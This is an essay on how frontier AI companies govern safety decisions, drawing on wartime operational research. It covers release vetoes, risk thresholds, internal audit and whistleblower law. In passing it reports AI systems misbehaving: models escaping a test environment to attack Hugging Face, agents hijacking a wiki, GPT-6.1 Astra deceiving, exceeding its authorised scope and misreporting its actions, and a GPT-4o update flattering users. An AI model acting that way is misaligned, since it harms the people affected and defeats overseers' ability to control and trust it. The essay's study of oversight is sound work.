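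Weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The company's models had recently escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin 2026) gives both sides of the dispute. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, and says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Neither side disputes that senior staff in separate teams now handle separate risks. Constantin thinks no single team now has the whole picture, though Jain could put it together if she has the time and staff to compare the teams' results.

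One advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that researchers in the same department as the people training a model are likely to hear about problems early. Fighter Command's section similarly benefited from its roots in the radar laboratory. But a research leader who receives a bad finding about a model may also be responsible for finishing that model. The Army's scientists worked mainly on improving equipment while they belonged to a radar laboratory, and broadened their subject after they left. A safety team under a research department may likewise spend most of its time on the useful work of making the next model a little safer, and less on whether the company should be building it so quickly.

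The published rules on who makes decisions are more settled than the organisation charts.

| Company | Who decides | Body that includes or belongs to the board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leadership, on the recommendation of a Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust is informed as well |
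| Google DeepMind | A Launch Review forum | The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers at Google and directors of its parent company, Alphabet |

The OpenAI row comes from the company's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, under which leadership may reject the group's advice. The last row comes from Google (2026).

### An auditor who reports to the board

Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that companies at the forefront of AI need internal auditors who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee. Bad news could then reach the board without going through the chief executive. The idea comes from a standard internal auditing model with three "lines". In an AI company, the first line would be the staff who build and run the models, and the second would be the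 people who monitor and advise on risk, including many safety researchers. The auditors are the third line and check whether the other two are doing their jobs.

Schuett expects auditors to find risk controls that do not work, give the board a more accurate idea of the danger, and be a contact for whistleblowers. Butt did something like this in 1941, when his figures on bombing accuracy reached the Prime Minister without needing Bomber Command's approval. An auditor at Anthropic could have asked the routine question of whether the weapons filters were running on every kind of traffic.

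Schuett acknowledges that auditors slow a company down, that senior managers may capture them, and that the benefits depend on how able the individual auditors are. A follow-up, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), examines the practical choices. Auditors could look beyond tests of single models, and the quality of their work would depend on how much technical information they saw. The company would have to choose between its own staff and outsiders, who may be more independent but create a security risk. It would also have to decide how often to audit without delaying everyone's work.

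The wartime record suggests that auditors would be a poor substitute for researchers who work beside the developers. Fighter Command's scientists did worse work after they moved a few miles away to Garston, and an auditor who visits twice a year is even more removed from the developers. Auditors would be better suited to checking what embedded researchers had told management and whether management had passed it on.

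They would also have to judge outcomes. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company has followed its policy's main procedures. Bomber Command would have passed such a review in March 1944, because it had formally adopted Dickins's advice on varying the routes before it ignored that advice in the Nuremberg raid.

### Before and after the chief executive decides

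A safety researcher who learns of a release date after the company has promised it to customers is in the same position as Coastal Command's scientists, who heard about the 600-pound bomb only after the staff had chosen it. So it matters who attends a body such as Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders, so a researcher's doubts may reach it only through a manager, who can soften them or leave them out, as Dickins could with Smeed's proposal on gun turrets.

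The important decision may also come well before any release meeting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI adopts this as a rule, its researchers will have a reason to be involved while the model is still unfinished and easier to change.

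Reporting directly to the chief executive helps most when he or she wants the answer. Dowding, on fighter losses, and Harris, on railway yards, both asked for figures they expected to support them. A chief executive who has told investors to expect a new model may not want the answer, and is more like Harris in the winter of the Berlin raids. Researchers can still speak frankly to such a person, but they also need to be able to tell someone else the same thing.

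Anthropic's procedure partly provides this. Its experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues comment on gaps and weak methods. The comments go with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether it is adequate. This is close to Larnder's rule that officers should attach their objections to a scientist's paper. Anthropic improves on that rule by also sending the report and comments to the board and the Trust, so the people who made the decision cannot keep the objections from them. However, the experts may also use the comments to revise the report, which can remove a disagreement without settling it.

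The board and the Trust normally receive all this after the chief executive has approved the report. Risk Reports appear every three to six months and may describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier, so a model can be in use before the directors read a full account of its risks. However, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Similarly, Tizard finished his objections to Cherwell's minute on bombing eleven days after Churchill had circulated it.

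The board and the Trust must approve a report when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends largely on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. This requirement is sensible, since a chief executive under pressure from competitors would find that argument especially tempting. But the policy leaves judgement calls on its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who normally approve the report. Presumably, then, the same officer decides whether the argument has played a large enough part to require approval from the board and the Trust.

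In each new report, Anthropic also has to record where its practice has departed from what it described in the last one. Under a similar rule, Harris would have had to explain to Portal why the Nuremberg raid ignored tactics he had ordered the week before. But Harris would have written the explanation himself, so Portal would have needed someone else at Bomber Command to tell him whether it was true.

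## Whether safety researchers should be able to stop a release

Blackett wanted scientists to advise and officers to decide, partly because officers would not have opened their records to people who could overrule them. AI companies have moved slightly away from that rule. Their safety frameworks, the published rules on the tests a model must pass and the safeguards it must have, give safety staff or a committee a formal say before a release, but executives normally make the final decision.

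### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the most detailed procedure. The Safety Advisory Group reviews what each important new model can do and how good its safeguards are. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the "go/no-go" decision and accepts any remaining risk.

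The executives can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". They appoint its members for a year at a time and choose its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. The board of directors can reverse a decision.

OpenAI keeps a record of the group's recommendations and reasoning, and any employee may ask for a summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, also requires the company to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would change that judgment. Neither document expressly requires the chief executive to record that he rejected the group's advice.

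At Anthropic, the decision to release a model belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If both must agree, as seems intended, the officer already has a veto. But that officer is a senior executive, not one of the researchers who draft the Risk Report. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to its Launch Review forum.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and the company confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports her explanation that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor':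 OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on keeping to the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting the actions it had taken.

Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, writes that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced the concerns, and calls the decision a delay, not a cancellation. Who made the decision is less clear. OpenAI presented it as the company's, and Jain explained it. Under the framework, it belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated, who could have been Jain.

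The Safety Advisory Group's role is also unclear. The framework mainly covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It treats deception mostly as something that could defeat the safeguards on a model already dangerous in one of those areas. That could have applied here, because OpenAI had just rated the previous Astra model at its highest level of danger for cyberattacks.

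The researchers' advice was enough without a veto, but their finding was fairly easy to accept. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it had plenty to sell. Customers would not have wanted a model that exceeded its permissions and misreported what it had done. The company was also under scrutiny after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Similarly, Harris acted readily on findings that helped Bomber Command do what it was already doing. A model that was honest, popular with customers and dangerous would have been a harder test of whether advice is enough.

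The stricter rules do add expense and delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from new security requirements, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from that November, says stricter requirements were slowing releases too. A company has reasons to advertise its caution, but a requirement that never delayed anything would have little value.

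### A release that went ahead

OpenAI had made the opposite choice in April 2025, over an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update did well in the company's tests and in trials with a small share of users, but some expert testers who tried it by hand thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, then began withdrawing it within days after users found that it flattered them excessively. That May, OpenAI called the release the wrong decision and promised to treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch even when it could not measure them precisely.

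The danger was much smaller than the ones the frameworks are meant to prevent, and the testers had doubts more than a firm objection. But the case shows how easily a company can overrule doubts when all the numbers support release, much as Slessor had complained of strategy by slide rule. Had the testers followed Blackett's advice to say nothing unless they could improve matters, they would not have raised their doubts at all.

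The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the kind of result OpenAI's promise should produce. If the testers had been able to delay the 2025 update for a week, someone would have had to find out what concerned them.

### Advice or a veto

A safety team that can veto a launch might hear fewer casual remarks from engineers, and the wartime scientists learned a good deal from such remarks. An engineer who notices something odd about a model a few days before launch loses little by mentioning it to a researcher who can only advise. If the researcher can cancel the launch, the engineer may want to be sure the problem is real before mentioning it, and by then the model may be out.

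If a safety team has a veto and does not use it, the chief executive can say that the team approved the release. The team then shares the blame for a decision that also depended on money and competition, which it was not hired to judge. An adviser can report a 10 per cent chance that something is wrong, but someone with a veto has to say yes or no, and colleagues' plans and perhaps their bonuses depend on the answer.

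A veto would also do little for a timid adviser. By Dyson's account, Dickins did not press the case against gun turrets even though he was free to, so he would have been unlikely to use a veto to ground the bombers.

The argument for a veto starts from cases where advice is given but has no effect. Harris agreed in writing to vary the routes to German cities, then ignored the advice for the raid on Nuremberg. Braver advisers, or advisers with better access to him, would have made no difference, because someone would have needed the power to stop the raid.

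A chief executive may also ignore good advice for reasons that make sense to the company. Suppose that waiting costs D and would reveal and fix any serious fault, and that a fault in a released model would do harm H. If p is the chance that there is such a fault, the company should wait whenever

p × H > D

Suppose a fault would do 100 times as much harm as a delay. Then the company should wait if the chance of a fault is above 1 per cent. But much of the harm from a fault would fall on people outside the company, and a chief executive who counts only a tenth of it will release the model unless the chance is above 10 per cent. Safety researchers have the opposite bias, because they would get much of the blame for a disaster and little of the credit for a prompt launch. If they count only a tenth of the harm from a delay, they will want to wait whenever the chance is above 0.1 per cent.

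| Chance of a serious fault | Best for everyone | Chief executive's choice | Safety team's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release | Release | Wait |
| 5% | Wait | Release | Wait |
| 20% | Wait | Wait | Wait |

A veto does harm in the first row, good in the second and nothing in the third. On these invented figures, the unnecessary wait in the first row causes an average loss of half of D, and the mistaken release in the second causes a loss of four times D. So a veto is worth having even if it causes several needless delays for each bad release it prevents. With a smaller H, for a fault like excessive flattery, a veto could easily do more harm than good, which is a reason to confine any veto to severe dangers.

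Competition complicates this. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A veto at one company may just let a less careful rival get ahead. But a chief executive can always make that argument, and the company will usually find it more convincing than it should.

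### Thresholds fixed in advance

A company can settle part of this question before the model exists. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended in 2023 that developers set risk thresholds beforehand, commit to safeguards for each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The researcher then only has to report a measurement, as Blackett wanted, because the executives have already promised how they will respond. Coastal Command's 30-second rule for attacks on submerged U-boats worked in much the same way.

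OpenAI's framework has a threshold like this for cyberattacks, called Critical. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards such a model would need, so it promised to halt further development until it had.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Some Astra training that met them continued. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and described the safeguards. The model was on sale before the end of the month.

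The threshold clearly had some effect, since a doubt was enough to trigger it. But OpenAI decided which safeguards were good enough, and did so in less than four weeks with a major product waiting. It also judged whether a partial pause met its promise to halt, a question that is open to argument.

Thresholds also depend on somebody noticing that a model is close to one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

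Choosing the wrong quantity to measure can be as bad as missing the threshold. Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, a convenient comparison because the older model's scores already exist. But if the rule is only that a new model must be no worse, the danger can still grow as models work on longer tasks. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions once in every thousand steps, at random. It will overstep at least once in about 10 per cent of tasks that take 100 steps, and in 63 per cent of those that take 1,000. OpenAI had noticed that summer that a model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

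Executives can also change a threshold. At OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the framework, but the company's leaders decide on them. They may lower their safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as they admit it publicly, the overall risk does not rise meaningfully and OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. In December the company proposed thresholds for all the leading developers to share, because a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. It did not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A shared threshold would be harder for one chief executive to change under pressure, though the companies might well agree on a lenient one.

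### Written reasons for overruling

A company could also leave the decision with the chief executive but require a written note whenever he rejects the safety team's advice. The note should contain the team's recommendation in its own words, the reason for rejecting it and the evidence that would change his mind. Writing it would take an afternoon. Harris never had to explain why he kept the gun turrets, so nobody knows what reasons he would have given.

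OpenAI must already justify accepting a risk and say when the justification would lapse. But if Altman released a model against the group's advice, the company could describe the safeguards at length in its justification and leave out the disagreement. An employee who asked for the group's recommendation might notice the omission, but the public probably would not.

The danger is that executives will ask the safety team to soften its advice so that they never have to overrule it. Larnder's scientists worked under a milder version of this pressure, since he wanted them to write reports that officers could simply agree with. An easily checked warning sign is that executives have never rejected the safety team's advice. If that is still true after thirty releases, either the team is unusually persuasive or it has learned to recommend what executives want.

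Written reasons also need a reader who can act on them before the launch. In practice that means the board.

### A hold that only the board can lift

OpenAI's board can reverse a release, but if the directors do nothing, the release goes ahead. With a hold, a formal objection from the head of safety would delay the release until the directors had considered it. The hold could expire after ten working days unless the directors extended it, so that it didn't become a permanent veto. The chief executive would still make every ordinary decision, and the safety team would only have to show that a question was serious enough for the board.

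OpenAI already uses a rule like this for its experiments. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The staff therefore do not have to prove that something is wrong before pausing the activity. The company can accept this because a pause is short and easy to reverse, and a ten-day hold on a release has some of the same advantages.

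A hold on releases would not cover a model that the company keeps for its own use, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before any release. The hold would have to apply to wide internal use as well. Jain said the standard itself was meant to keep development safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users".

The hold would also be weak if the company's leaders could remove the person who used it. OpenAI's leaders can decline to reappoint a member of the Safety Advisory Group after a year, so a member who held up one launch might be gone by the next. The board would have to control that appointment. Anthropic's rule that the board must approve some Risk Reports is a partial hold, but whether it applies depends on which argument the company relies on, and a researcher's objection does not trigger it.

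The harder problem is that directors would have ten days to settle a technical dispute between a chief executive and a head of safety. Mr Justice Singleton had five weeks to judge what bombing could achieve, and he could not settle the question without analysts of his own. Directors would need advice from somebody who already knew the model. The outside assessors whom OpenAI admitted in November might give them a second opinion in time, although the company did not bring them in to rule on releases.

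## Protecting safety researchers who report unwelcome findings

OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, about six weeks before it announced that it would let outside assessors in. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports the allegation that they had given confidential information to an outside AI-safety organisation. According to Bloomberg, some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

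Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. He wrote on X that the reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni was working on OpenAI's commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. The researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

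OpenAI has not said publicly what the three shared or with whom, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Most of their former colleagues probably cannot either, but the firings will still affect them. An engineer who knows only that three people lost their jobs after dealing with outsiders will be more careful about what he tells the next evaluator. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that the company's statements about their dismissal had already chilled a culture of open disagreement about safety.

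The assessors who arrived in November are supposed to talk to employees. They will learn more if OpenAI has told its staff in writing what they may share and who can quickly settle doubtful cases. This guidance would help before a decision is made, whereas a court ruling on whether OpenAI treated Korbak fairly would probably come long after any decision his information could have changed.

### What companies let researchers publish

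OpenAI's position resembles Larnder's bargain, which combined frankness inside the headquarters with control over what left it. But that bargain also obliged officers to let criticism reach the Commander-in-Chief. A company that controls what information leaves it, without a similar duty to let criticism reach its leaders, takes the benefit of the bargain without the obligation.

Companies also exercise this control by reviewing papers. Google DeepMind tightened its review in 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report in which seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to passages reprinted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and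 researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper deserved publication.

According to the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us, a paper can also be held back because it might make Google's Gemini models look worse than their rivals. DeepMind defended the changes by saying they helped researchers by making things clear early on. If the blog is right, this restriction would affect safety papers more than most, because DeepMind's researchers can study Gemini more closely than any other model, so many of the faults they find will be Gemini's. Under Larnder's rule, they could still write about such a fault if they described it as one that language models in general may have.

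A six-month wait also matters more for a safety finding than for a new algorithm. OpenAI launched at least three models in September 2026, and at that pace a paper held for six months may describe a model that most customers have stopped using. Other researchers could still use the paper's method, but a rival company that released a model with the same fault during the wait would have learned of it too late.

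At OpenAI, the complaints in 2025 came from economists. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reprints the opening of a Wired report in which four people said the company had become hesitant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. Tom Cunningham left the economic research team that September. In his farewell message, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope. Four anonymous sources and a farewell message do not prove that the company suppressed any particular finding, but at least two people seem to have left partly because of these concerns.

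Since then the argument has moved from publishing papers to disclosing incidents. Nolan writes that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed it only after independent researchers had done so. The company has conceded that it needs clearer disclosure standards. In the week of the firings, it announced that it had alerted more than 100 organisations to unwanted activity by its agents.

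Outside investigators can also publish findings, as METR did in its late-August report on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave METR and a second group, Redwood Research, only six days inside the company, which critics thought was too little time and access. At Coastal Command, nobody outside could have written about the crews' poor aim, because only the command had the photographs.

Publication seldom helps before a decision, because a paper usually appears after the model it describes, and the safety report that accompanies a launch comes out after the decision. But if everyone knows that a safety report is due, people may raise its questions before the decision, provided that its writers are free to include unwelcome answers.

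### California's law

A 2025 California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), forbids large AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. A company that edited a finding about a severe danger out of such a report, as Coastal Command edited out its own poor performance, might be breaking this law.

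SB 53's employee protections came into force on 1 January 2026. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, the law protects any employee who reports a breach of it to the authorities. Only a "covered employee", defined as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, is also protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

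Most safety researchers are probably protected. It is unclear whether others are, and LawAI expects that a court may have to decide. A broad reading would protect anyone who works on information security, but a narrow one would protect only the part of a safety team that deals with catastrophes. Neither reading protects contractors or outside evaluators, although companies often use contractors to test models.

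The law also applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only two such companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI, though there may be more now. A company that builds a dangerous model with less computing would fall outside the law.

A catastrophic risk is the danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, whereas New York's law covers significant harm to even one person.

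A researcher's evidence will often fit these definitions badly. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts as a critical safety incident, unless it happens in a test designed to bring out the behaviour. The findings that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra came from evaluations, so a researcher who wanted to take them to the authorities would have had to argue that they were evidence of a danger as large as the law requires, even though the model had not yet harmed anyone.

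The more useful route may be the one for ordinary breaches, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework. If an OpenAI employee had reasonable cause to believe that the partial pause in August 2026 broke the company's promise to halt development, he could have told the Attorney General, with legal protection against dismissal. But a company can make such reports less likely by writing a vaguer framework. OpenAI is rewriting its own, so its staff have reason to care how precise the new promises are.

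Employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. METR is none of these. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI whom Nolan quotes, knows of no law that would protect disclosures to private safety organisations, and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. He has a point about secrets in general, because anyone, including a competitor, could set up a safety organisation. The objection is weaker when the company has invited the evaluator. A narrow law could protect what an employee tells such an evaluator about the matter under investigation, and leave everything else to the company's rules.

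### Proof, penalties and delay

Under the section, reproduced by FindLaw, an employee who sues must first show that his report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against him. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee, because a company can nearly always name another reason. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. But her concerns were about child safety, so unless she had also reported a breach of the law, SB 53 would probably not have helped her.

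A judge can also order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order is the only remedy in the law that could return a researcher to work before a model ships.

The financial remedies are less impressive. California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a "large" developer under SB 53, that is about ten minutes' revenue. Employees who win their cases can recover legal fees. LawAI expects that they could win damages too, but a critical article on Tech Policy Press argues that the act provides no compensatory or punitive damages and predicts lawsuits over what relief is available.

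Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send anyone who uses it a monthly update, and show their directors the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter. They do not have to show a report to a director or officer accused in it. The reports therefore reach the board without having to go through one chief like Dickins.

The channel is slow, however. OpenAI released Astra less than two months after warning about its hacking ability on 7 August 2026. An employee who filed a concern that day could have had one update by the release, and the directors need not have seen the concern if they had received that quarter's reports in July. Anonymity also gives little protection in a small team. If only five people knew a test result, an executive who reads about it can narrow the source to those five. An employee may use the channel in good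 faith without "reasonable cause", but then has no claim under this section if the company identifies and punishes him.

A report to the Attorney General can arrive sooner, but LawAI finds that the office has no clear power to intervene when nobody has broken a law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make the companies change what they do. A company may therefore still sell the model even if the employee is protected.

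### Europe and Congress

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 is wider in some respects. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies it to reports of violations of the Act. The table compares the directive with SB 53 and the main federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

| | SB 53 | EU directive with the AI Act | Grassley's bill |
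|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Covered employees for catastrophic risks; any employee for breaches of law | Employees, contractors, shareholders and former staff | Employees; a later version adds contractors |
| What they may report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of law | Breaches of the AI Act | Substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security, as well as breaches of law |
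| To whom | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers or colleagues who can act | The employer or a public authority; the public in limited cases | People inside the company or the government |
| Help against retaliation | Court orders, legal fees and a heavier burden of proof on the employer | A burden of proof on the employer and penalties under national law | Remedies in court, without forced arbitration |
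| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force | Not yet law in August 2026 |

The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A researcher who found that a company had skipped such an assessment could therefore report a breach without waiting for an accident or estimating the number of deaths. The directive also protects relatives, which SB 53 does not. LawAI thinks this gap matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. But the directive takes effect through the laws of EU countries, and its protection for a researcher employed in San Francisco or London is much less clear.

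Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, prefer Grassley's bill to existing law because it would protect employees who warn of dangers that are not illegal. They imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment, as one did before it attacked Hugging Face, and told the government. It is unclear whether present law would have protected that employee. Under Grassley's bill, the employee would need to reasonably believe that the danger was specific and substantial, but not that it would cost a billion dollars.

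In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act includes its own version of them. Other proposals could take protection away. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If that covered SB 53's employee provisions and a federal replacement was weaker, researchers in California would have less protection than they do now.

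### The terms of 2024

In the clearest case of a company paying for silence, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks were not yet illegal. They also argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports.

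The letter called for an anonymous way to reach a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. SB 53 provides for the first two. It also forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making the disclosures it protects, so a company cannot pay a safety researcher to keep a catastrophic risk from the Attorney General. That section does not prevent a company from paying the same researcher not to talk to newspapers or to the kind of independent organisation the letter described.

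### Leaving

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 from Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model. After three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, he wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Either he had not agreed to stay quiet, or he spoke despite such an agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure they were under. He also thought people inside could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

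Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in reply that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human. No analyst at Coastal Command could have told a newspaper anything comparable. But Anthropic itself talks about the danger Hubinger described, and discussing it does a company less harm than revealing a specific fault in a model it is about to sell.

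David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI, had a job closer to that of an embedded analyst. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches over three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In The Atlantic on 3 October, he called the company's culture "broken" and said its sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

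Robinson's main argument challenges Blackett's advice to treat a weapon's first months in use as part of its trials. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's criticism of "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. He wrote that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. Blackett's approach was reasonable for a depth charge, because a failure let one U-boat escape and the analysts learned from it. It is a worse method if a single failure could be a disaster, and Robinson thinks AI companies need the rigour of a nuclear plant.

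Five days after Robinson's essay, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped to create modern AI, wrote a letter calling on employees who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He addressed it to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had once played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that the work he loved could do no harm. Anyone who stays for the sake of influence has a similar reason to overestimate that influence.

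### The case for staying

The best evidence for staying at an AI company is the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved after its own researchers raised concerns. Outsiders could have done this only if OpenAI had chosen to show them the model in time. Researchers who leave can speak more freely, but they soon know less about the company's current work.

Departures also change the makeup of the safety team. If the people most worried about a release leave first, the remaining team will agree with the chief executive more often, and outsiders may take that agreement as reassurance.

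Staying does not always work either. Robinson stayed through 12 launches and concluded that the company had not changed enough. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, and thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. If he is right, a frank and well-placed researcher will win small arguments but lose the large one, which is roughly what happened to the scientists at Bomber Command.

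Researchers can also speak together without leaving their jobs. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reproduces a statement by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies that governments, industry and society may need the option to buy time if AI starts to improve faster than people can control it. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the statement. Signing it was safer than reporting a fault, because the signatories asked for something their employers also wanted. But a thousand signatures make it harder for an executive to dismiss the worry as one person's temperament.

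A researcher deciding whether to leave could keep a dated list of what they found, what they recommended and what the company did, and a colleague could check it. The danger of wishful thinking that Bengio describes is greatest when people rely on memory. If the list shows several large findings and only small changes by the company, that would be a good reason to leave.

A resignation usually comes too late to affect the decision that provoked it. It can help earlier if an executive knows that a respected researcher might resign and explain why. This works only if the researcher can afford to leave.

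### Shares

Many AI companies pay staff partly in shares that they receive over several years, so anyone who leaves early gives some up. Suppose a researcher owns $1 million in shares and expects another $3 million over the next three years. If a frank report raises her chance of dismissal by 5 percentage points, it costs her $150,000 on average. If the report also becomes public and takes 5 per cent off the company's value, she loses another $200,000, even if nobody retaliates against her.

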